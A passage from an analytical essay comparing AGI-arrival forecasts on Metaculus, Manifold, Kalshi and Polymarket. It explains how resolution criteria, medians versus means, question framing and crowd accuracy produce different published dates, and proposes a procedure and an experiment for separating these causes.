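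Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between the first weakly general system and the first superintelligent one. In October 2025, the median of 332 forecasters was 32.8 months, down from an earlier figure of 42.2, with quartiles of 9.5 and 135 months. Adding 32.8 months to the median date then forecast for the weakly general system gives July 2030, which would put superintelligence three years before the forecast date for general AI.

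That sum is misleading because both waiting times have long right tails, which makes the median of the total later than the sum of the medians. If the two waits are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined median is around the start of 2033, close to the general question's June 2033. Independence is only an assumption, but the example shows why readers shouldn't add published medians together.

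The July values may already be out of date. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They consider this milestone reached when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Until then, the earliest forecast among them was Daniel Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of arrival before 2029.

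They changed their forecasts after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Their forecasts don't answer either Metaculus question, because a superhuman AI researcher doesn't need to build a model car or play *Montezuma's Revenge*, but Metaculus users would probably still take the news into account.

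### Manifold's date markets

The Manifold market that copies the general question can be compared unusually directly with Metaculus because it uses the same criteria. In April 2026, it displayed an "expected" value of 2036.38, or about May 2036, which was 3.7 years later than the Metaculus median of the month before. The market had 23 traders and apparently about 12,000 mana in trading, while Metaculus had about 1,800 forecasters. The market runs to 2100, and the Metaculus question runs to 2200.

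Another Manifold market, "AGI When? [High Quality Turing Test]", uses a demanding Turing test as its sign of AGI. The test doesn't involve a robot, so a system could settle this market years before it met Metaculus' general criteria. In February 2025, *Forecasting AGI* used Manifold's prices to estimate the probability that AGI would arrive by each date. The probability rose quickly at first and more slowly after 2029, and the author thought this was about right. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2029, it may be harder to build than people expected, and governments will have had more time to agree on rules or even a pause.

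That argument is about the chance that AGI arrives in each later year, given that it hasn't come yet. A CDF can also flatten while that chance stays constant, because the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived shrinks each year. So the curve's shape is only weak evidence that Manifold's traders had pauses or hidden difficulties in mind.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

TechBullion reports that Kalshi's traders in January 2026 gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and that Polymarket's traders put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%. It doesn't give the markets' rules, trading volume or exact deadlines, so these prices are harder to interpret than the Metaculus medians.

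The lack of an exact deadline alone makes a large difference, because "by 2030" could mean before 2030 starts or before it ends. The next table shows the median implied by each price, assuming a constant yearly hazard from the start of 2026.

| Price | If the deadline is the start of that year | If the deadline is the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: 40% by 2030 | mid-2031 | late 2032 |
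| Polymarket: 9% by 2027 | spring 2033 | autumn 2040 |

The Polymarket figure is too far below 50% to give a median date, as with the three-rung ladder earlier. The Kalshi figure covers only OpenAI, so a median date based on it would too. If every question defined AGI the same way, the chance that at least one company reaches it would have to be at least as high as OpenAI's. But a straight line between the lower quartile and the median of Metaculus' general question in October 2025 gives only about a 32% chance that at least one developer will reach it by the start of 2030.

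A reader of a contract like Kalshi's also needs to know who decides that a company has achieved AGI. If the rules accept the company's own announcement, the contract is partly a forecast of what the company's executives will choose to say, and they might have reasons to claim AGI early or to avoid claiming it at all. Metaculus has asked about announcements directly. In late October 2025, its community gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim during 2025 to have developed AGI. With two months left in the year, that question was much narrower than the date questions.

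### The questions side by side

| Question | What settles it | Robot needed? | Range | Participants | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests: chat, pronouns, SAT maths, a video game; the developers' credible statement can suffice | No | March 2020 to January 2200, both bounds open | about 1,800 | median 23 August 2028 (26 July 2026) |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four tests: two-hour Turing test, model car, exam questions, programming; the developers' credible statement can suffice | Yes | to December 2199, upper bound open | about 1,900 | median October 2032 (26 July 2026) |
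| Manifold, copy of the general question | Same as Metaculus | Yes | to 2100 | 23 | expected value 2036.4 (April 2026) |
| Kalshi, OpenAI achieves AGI by 2030 | Depends on the contract's rules | Depends on the rules | yes/no | | 40% (January 2026) |
| Polymarket, AGI by 2027 | Depends on the contract's rules | Depends on the rules | yes/no | | 9% (early 2026) |

### The combined dashboard

Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard* describes a site from Goodheart Labs that plots AGI forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi over time on a single chart. Scene Wiki's *Nathan Young* credits what is apparently the same dashboard to Young, who has moderated Metaculus and written questions for it.

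In February 2026, the site used five sources:

- Metaculus' question on weakly general AI
- Metaculus' question on general AI
- Metaculus' question on when an AI will first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test
- Manifold's "AGI When? [High Quality Turing Test]"
- Kalshi's contract on whether AI will pass the Turing test before 2030

Each has its own chart, and a chart at the top, headed "AGI Timeline Forecasts", combines them. Readers can switch between linear and logarithmic axes and download the data. The site describes the top chart as showing "median year predictions from multiple forecasting sources", but gives no formula for combining them.

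Any formula would have to include the Kalshi contract, which gives a probability for one deadline rather than a year. As with the three-rung ladder, someone has to choose a curve to turn Kalshi's price into a median before it can join the other four lines.

The choice of weights matters too. Three of the five sources are Metaculus questions, so a plain average would give Metaculus 60% of the weight, and many of the same people probably forecast on all three. Three of the five are also about Turing tests, and only one requires a robot. An equally weighted average of the July 2026 Metaculus medians for weakly general AI and general AI would fall in September 2030, two years after the first and two years before the second, and would not answer any question that has been asked.

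## How much of the gap between platforms comes from the mechanism

Two platforms can publish different AGI dates because their questions have different resolution criteria, they collect and combine forecasts differently, different people take part, or one displays a median and the other a mean. If one site shows 2032 and another shows 2036, the two crowds may not disagree, though a reader will probably assume they do. To find out, the reader has to estimate how much each of the other causes could contribute, which is easiest when the rest stay fixed.

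### One belief, many dates

The table collects the dates that earlier sections worked out for the example belief, whose median is 2033.0. The belief is the same in every row.

| Mechanism | Date a reader would take from it | Distance from the median | What it reports correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve on Metaculus, cut off at 2027 | 2037.4 | +4.4 years | very little (14% by 2030 instead of 30%) |
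| Four answer ranges, as on GJ Open | 2033.9 | +0.9 | 30% by 2030 |
| Linear scalar market, 2027–2050 | 2036.7 | +3.7 | the mean, with later dates counted as 2050 |
| Linear scalar market, 2027–2100 | 2044.2 | +11.2 | the mean, with later dates counted as 2100 |
| Logarithmic scalar market, 2027–2100 | 2034.7 | +1.7 | a geometric mean |
| Yes/no ladder that ends in 2030 | 2032.0 to 2032.8 | −1.0 to −0.2 | 30% by 2030 |

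The dates run from 2032.0 to 2044.2, so design alone can produce a gap of about twelve years. Most of that gap comes from reading a mean as if it were a median. The rows that estimate a median differ by at most 5.4 years, or 1.9 years if the single logistic curve is excluded. A forecaster can correct that curve's error by adding a second curve.

The gap is even smaller for the chance of arrival by 2030. The ladder and the answer ranges both give 30%, and a Metaculus forecast made of a narrow and a wide curve gives 28%. This chance can't be worked out from a scalar market's single price, because many different distributions fit the same price.

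### One platform, two questions

Metaculus' two AGI questions share a mechanism, display the same statistic and probably attract many of the same people, so the gap between their dates comes mostly from their criteria. The general AI question has a robot requirement and a harder Turing test than the weakly general AI question. On 30 October 2025, Metaculus showed 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, a gap of five years and eight months. By July 2026, the gap was four years and two months. The forum post *Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent* calculated a gap of four years and nine months from another pair of medians.

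Much smaller differences in wording can matter even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

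Grace and colleagues don't know why the question about tasks and the question about occupations got different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs. Respondents may also have thought "occupations" included more physical work. Someone comparing AGI questions would probably have treated these two as having the same criteria.

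### The same people asked in two formats

The survey also contains the cleanest test of how a question's format affects the forecast date. The researchers randomly assigned half of the respondents to say how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities, and the other half to give probabilities for fixed numbers of years. For tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two groups of people are unlikely to explain the gap.

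The effect appears in the raw answers, so the curves that the researchers fitted to them didn't create it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the median respondent said 20 years when asked when the chance would reach 50%. But when asked for the chance within a given number of years, the median respondent said 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years.

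Forecasters who enter quantiles on Metaculus choose dates for fixed probabilities, while GJ Open forecasters assign probabilities to fixed date ranges and Kalshi traders set prices for fixed deadlines. If forecasters reacted to these formats as the AI researchers did, Kalshi and GJ Open would produce later dates than Metaculus even with identical criteria and the same people.

The effect is probably smaller on platforms than in the survey. Researchers in the survey typed three numbers and never saw the resulting curve, whereas Metaculus shows forecasters their median and quartiles next to the graph, which makes inconsistencies easier to notice. Traders can also profit from prices that are too low. But no one seems to have measured the effect on these platforms, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still lists framing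 effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

Adamczewski also shows how much the published forecast depends on how the answers are combined. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, which moved the 50% date to 2073. He had very low confidence that the median was the better choice. Averaging years would have been much worse, because a few people entered enormous numbers. For occupations, the median answer to the 50% question was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

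### The same question on two platforms

Manifold's copy of Metaculus' general question comes closest to a controlled comparison of the platforms. The table compares Manifold's April 2026 reading and two earlier ones with the nearest available Metaculus medians.

| Manifold copy | Displayed year | Metaculus median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | 2036.04 | April 2030 (22 February 2025) | 5.8 years |
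| 15 December 2025 | 2036.04 | May 2033 (24 December 2025) | 2.7 years |
| 18 April 2026 | 2036.38 | September 2032 (March 2026) | 3.7 years |

Manifold's date was later than Metaculus's each time. But Manifold showed 2036.04 in April 2025 and again eight months later, with 23 traders on both dates. The gap halved because Metaculus users changed their forecasts, while probably nobody was trading on Manifold.

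A busier market isn't necessarily steadier. Manifold's *AGI When?* market, about a demanding Turing test, had about 1,100 traders and displayed 2031 on 8 April 2025. By 18 May it displayed 2034, although its total trading volume had grown by only about 1%. That shift is about as large as the difference between the forecasts for the copied question and the original.

Two crowds may also disagree when their figures are similar. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, whose description links to the Metaculus question on weakly general AI, stood at 29% in March 2025. On 21 December 2024, the Metaculus forecast had a lower quartile of September 2025 and a median of December 2026. If probability rises in a straight line between those dates, that forecast gave a chance of about 31% by the end of 2025. If forecasters then ruled out the twelve weeks that had passed by mid-March,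 the chance would fall to 25%.

The apparent match between the two platforms could be a coincidence, with the Manifold market's looser criteria and stricter judge offsetting each other. That market depends on whether its creator and a majority of industry experts think that weak AGI has arrived, regardless of how any system does at *Montezuma's Revenge*. The creator wrote that he basically expected a system to deserve the name but was betting on "no" because he doubted that the experts would say so. He might have forecast a much higher probability on the Metaculus question.

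Real-money exchanges offer many more pairs. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, used language models to find equivalent markets among more than 100,000 events on ten platforms and checked samples by hand. About 6% of events had a related market on another platform. Even in the most heavily traded pairs, prices typically stayed 2% to 4% apart after trading costs. In early 2025, for example, Polymarket priced the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 27%, and Kalshi priced it at 24%.

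The number of years such a gap represents depends on where it falls on the curve. If a 2033 contract trades three cents too high, the example belief's median moves about five months earlier. If it trades three cents too low, the median moves about a year later. The same three cents can move the 80% quantile by 15 years. Two platforms can therefore show very different late quantiles even when their prices hardly differ.

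Gebele and Matthes attribute these gaps to market frictions rather than different beliefs. A trader who buys yes on one platform and no on the other can't cancel the two positions against each other, so she has to tie up money on both until the event settles. This explains why price gaps last, but it doesn't show that the two crowds agreed, since Gebele and Matthes observed only prices.

Their work also shows how easy it is to miss a difference in criteria. Kalshi and Polymarket both list markets on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. The software and a human checker both classified the two as the same market. The criteria for an AGI question can differ in many more ways that are easy to miss.

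### Does one crowd forecast better?

If one platform's users are more accurate, a reader has a reason to trust its date when the platforms' resolution criteria match. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compares the two platforms' forecasts on 64 yes/no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Over the time each question was open on both platforms, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.084 on Metaculus and 0.107 on Manifold, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the questions.

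The difference in Brier scores can move a forecast date by years. If Metaculus' forecasts were perfectly calibrated and Manifold's departures from them were pure noise, Manifold's prices would typically be √(0.107 − 0.084) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, away from Metaculus' probabilities. Under the example belief, raising every cumulative probability by 15 points moves the median from 2033.0 to 2030.75, and lowering them by 15 points moves it to 2038.25. Noise of that size could explain the two smaller gaps in the table above and most of the largest, which is 5.8 years.

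However, this is a weak basis for ranking the two sites. The analyst worked for Metaculus, which he disclosed, and the bot's operator had picked questions by personal preference, many of them about the war in Ukraine. Metaculus also had far more forecasters per question, and one commenter suspected that some of the Manifold markets had only a handful of trades. The analyst guessed that Metaculus would still win with equal numbers, but called this "mere intuition". The result may therefore reflect thin trading more than a weakness of markets in general. Evidence about thin markets is still relevant to the AGI question, though, because the Manifold copy has 23 traders.

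Larger collections show smaller differences. wasabipesto's *Calibration City* reports on a successor site that had linked 931 markets across Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, where Kalshi led by only a few per cent and no platform was best on every topic. Metaculus did best on science, perhaps the closest category to AGI. A similar project, Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy*, had found 43 questions with matching criteria on Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold but wasn't ready to publish results.

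Kalshi and Polymarket can be compared more closely on elections, because both list contracts on the same contests. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) gives their Brier scores for seven contests. Polymarket's score was lower in every one, but by no more than 0.031. Kalshi ran its markets on individual House districts for only six days, and these were lightly traded and less accurate.

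Unmatched comparisons can rank platforms differently. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses an analysis of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 US elections, in which PredictIt, a small exchange with tight limits on each trader's stake, outperformed both Kalshi and Polymarket. The paper warns that the platforms differ in many ways, so the result can't show that the limits helped. Hypermind (2026), a company that runs a play-money market, reports that it was about as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi. It matched the scoring methods, which doesn't ensure that the questions matched, and it was assessing its own product.

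Manifold prices also tend to be too high. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that prices early in a market's life were about 8 percentage points higher than the share of markets that settled as yes. The bias fell to 6 points halfway through and 1 point near the end. If this bias applied equally to every deadline on a date ladder, the example belief's median would appear to be 2031.8, more than a year too early.

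Putting one question to several groups through one mechanism would give better evidence of the crowd's effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) did this with a question about METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time. The median forecast for the best result by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours, so the three groups expected nearly the same progress. All three may have been too cautious, since METR added a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey ended.

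That agreement was about a quantity measured within months, and the accuracy comparisons mostly involve yes/no questions. Gebele and Matthes excluded both number markets and play-money sites. None of these studies scores two platforms on the same date questions, so they can't show how much of a gap in AGI dates comes from one crowd being better at forecasting.

### A procedure for comparing two dates

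A reader can go through the causes in this order:

1. Compare the criteria word by word, including who decides and what happens if the event never comes. If they differ, look for two questions on one platform that differ in a similar way, and use the gap between them as a rough allowance.
2. Check that both figures come from about the same time and that people have been updating them. A price that hasn't moved for months is really a forecast from the last trade.
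3. Convert both figures to a probability by a common date. If one platform publishes only a mean, work out the mean of the other platform's distribution, because a mean can't be turned into a probability without guessing the shape of the curve.
4. Correct for range and tails. Both distributions need the same last date and the same treatment of "never", and cheap or distant contracts need an allowance for the price distortions described earlier.
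5. Compare what is left with the 2% to 4% by which equivalent contracts routinely differ. Anything larger may be a disagreement.

The copied question is a good test. The criteria match, so the first step removes none of the gap. Manifold displays an expected value, so under the second half of step 3 the Metaculus distribution has to be converted to a mean, with every date after 2100 counted as 2100.

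In February 2025, Metaculus' lower and upper quartiles for the arrival of AGI were October 2026 and April 2038, with a 1.7% chance of arrival after 2199. For December 2025, the nearest complete set of quartiles is from the end of October, and the nearest figure for arrival after 2199, 1.4%, is from August. In the calculation, cumulative probability rises in straight-line segments up to the upper quartile. After that, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived falls as a power of the time since the forecast, from 25% at the upper quartile to Metaculus' figure for 2199.

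The result depends on the market's scale, which can't be inferred from the displayed year, so the table covers both possibilities. The logarithmic version counts years from 2025.

| | Spring 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Year displayed on Manifold | 2036.0 | 2036.0 |
| Metaculus median | 2030.3 | 2033.4 |
| Gap as published | Manifold 5.8 years later | Manifold 2.7 years later |
| Metaculus forecast on a linear scale to 2100 | 2037.3 | 2041.2 |
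| Gap after conversion | Manifold 1.3 years earlier | Manifold 5.1 years earlier |
| Metaculus forecast on a logarithmic scale to 2100 | 2031.1 | 2034.7 |
| Gap after conversion | Manifold 4.9 years later | Manifold 1.3 years later |

If the scale is linear, the published gap has the wrong sign. In the spring of 2025, Manifold's published forecast date was almost six years later than Metaculus', but it was 1.3 years earlier once both forecasts were expressed as means. That difference is equivalent to less than two cents on a 75-year range, which is within the usual gap between identical contracts. Between spring and December, the converted Metaculus forecast moved 3.9 years later while the Manifold price stayed the same. This shift accounts for most of the 5.1 years in the last column and leaves little more than a year to explain.

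If the scale is logarithmic, 4.9 years of the original 5.8-year gap remain in the spring. That remainder would be a real difference between the two crowds, or at least between 1,499 forecasters and 23 traders. By December, only 1.3 years remain, but the Manifold price hadn't moved, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that anyone on Manifold had been persuaded.

The tail adds further uncertainty, because the quartiles don't show how the last 25% of the probability is spread between the upper quartile and 2199. If almost all of it fell immediately after the upper quartile, the December mean on a linear scale would be 2036.6 and the gap would nearly vanish. If the Manifold market ran to 2200, as the Metaculus question does, the converted means would be about two and a half years later. Without the market's scale and Metaculus' full CDF, we can't tell which platform's forecast was later in December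 2025. A reader who had both could remove most of this uncertainty in a few minutes.

### Why the causes can't simply be added up

The gap between two platforms can't be divided into a share from the mechanism and a share from the crowd, because the size of each effect depends on the other. Suppose one crowd holds the example belief and another is sure that AGI will arrive between 2035 and 2039, with the probability spread evenly over those four years.

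| | Platform that displays the median | Linear scalar market to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd with the example belief | 2033.0 | 2044.2 |
| Confident crowd | 2037.0 | 2037.0 |

If the first crowd uses the platform with the median and the confident crowd uses the scalar market, the platform publishes 2033 and the market publishes 2037, a gap of 4 years. If an analyst changes the mechanism first and then the crowd, the mechanism contributes 11.2 years and the crowd −7.2. If the analyst changes the crowd first, the crowd contributes all 4 years and the mechanism none. Both orders add up to the same gap, and neither is more correct.

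The mechanism may partly determine who joins a platform. The analyst who compared Metaculus with Manifold quotes a remark that Metaculus has "a more hardcore user base, because it's less fun". Someone with a strong opinion about AGI has more reason to join a market, where she can back it with a large stake, than a pool. Platforms also influence each other. The same analyst suggested writing a bot that would trade on Manifold according to Metaculus' forecasts. If many traders did this, the two platforms' dates would converge without any new information, and the small gap would make the mechanisms look more alike than they are.

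Only an experiment could separate these effects. It would need to recruit one pool of forecasters, randomly assign them to mechanisms, give everyone the same criteria on the same day, and offer incentives of similar size. To measure how mechanism and criteria interact, it would also have to vary the criteria, such as by including or omitting the robot. And it would need to separately record what people believed beforehand, but for only a random half of them, because writing down a distribution could change how they trade.

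Recruiting enough participants would be a problem, because a market with 25 traders produces only one price. Testing four mechanisms with two versions of the criteria gives eight combinations. Ten separate markets or pools per combination, with 25 people in each, would require 2,000 people, somewhat fewer than took part in the survey of AI researchers. Ten observations per combination would be enough to detect a shift as large as the eleven years between the median and the linear scalar market, but probably not a shift of one year.

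Such an experiment could show how far each mechanism moves a forecast of the AGI date, but not which one is most accurate. To test accuracy, the organisers would have to add questions with equally skewed answers that resolve within a year or two, such as the date of a company's next major product release.
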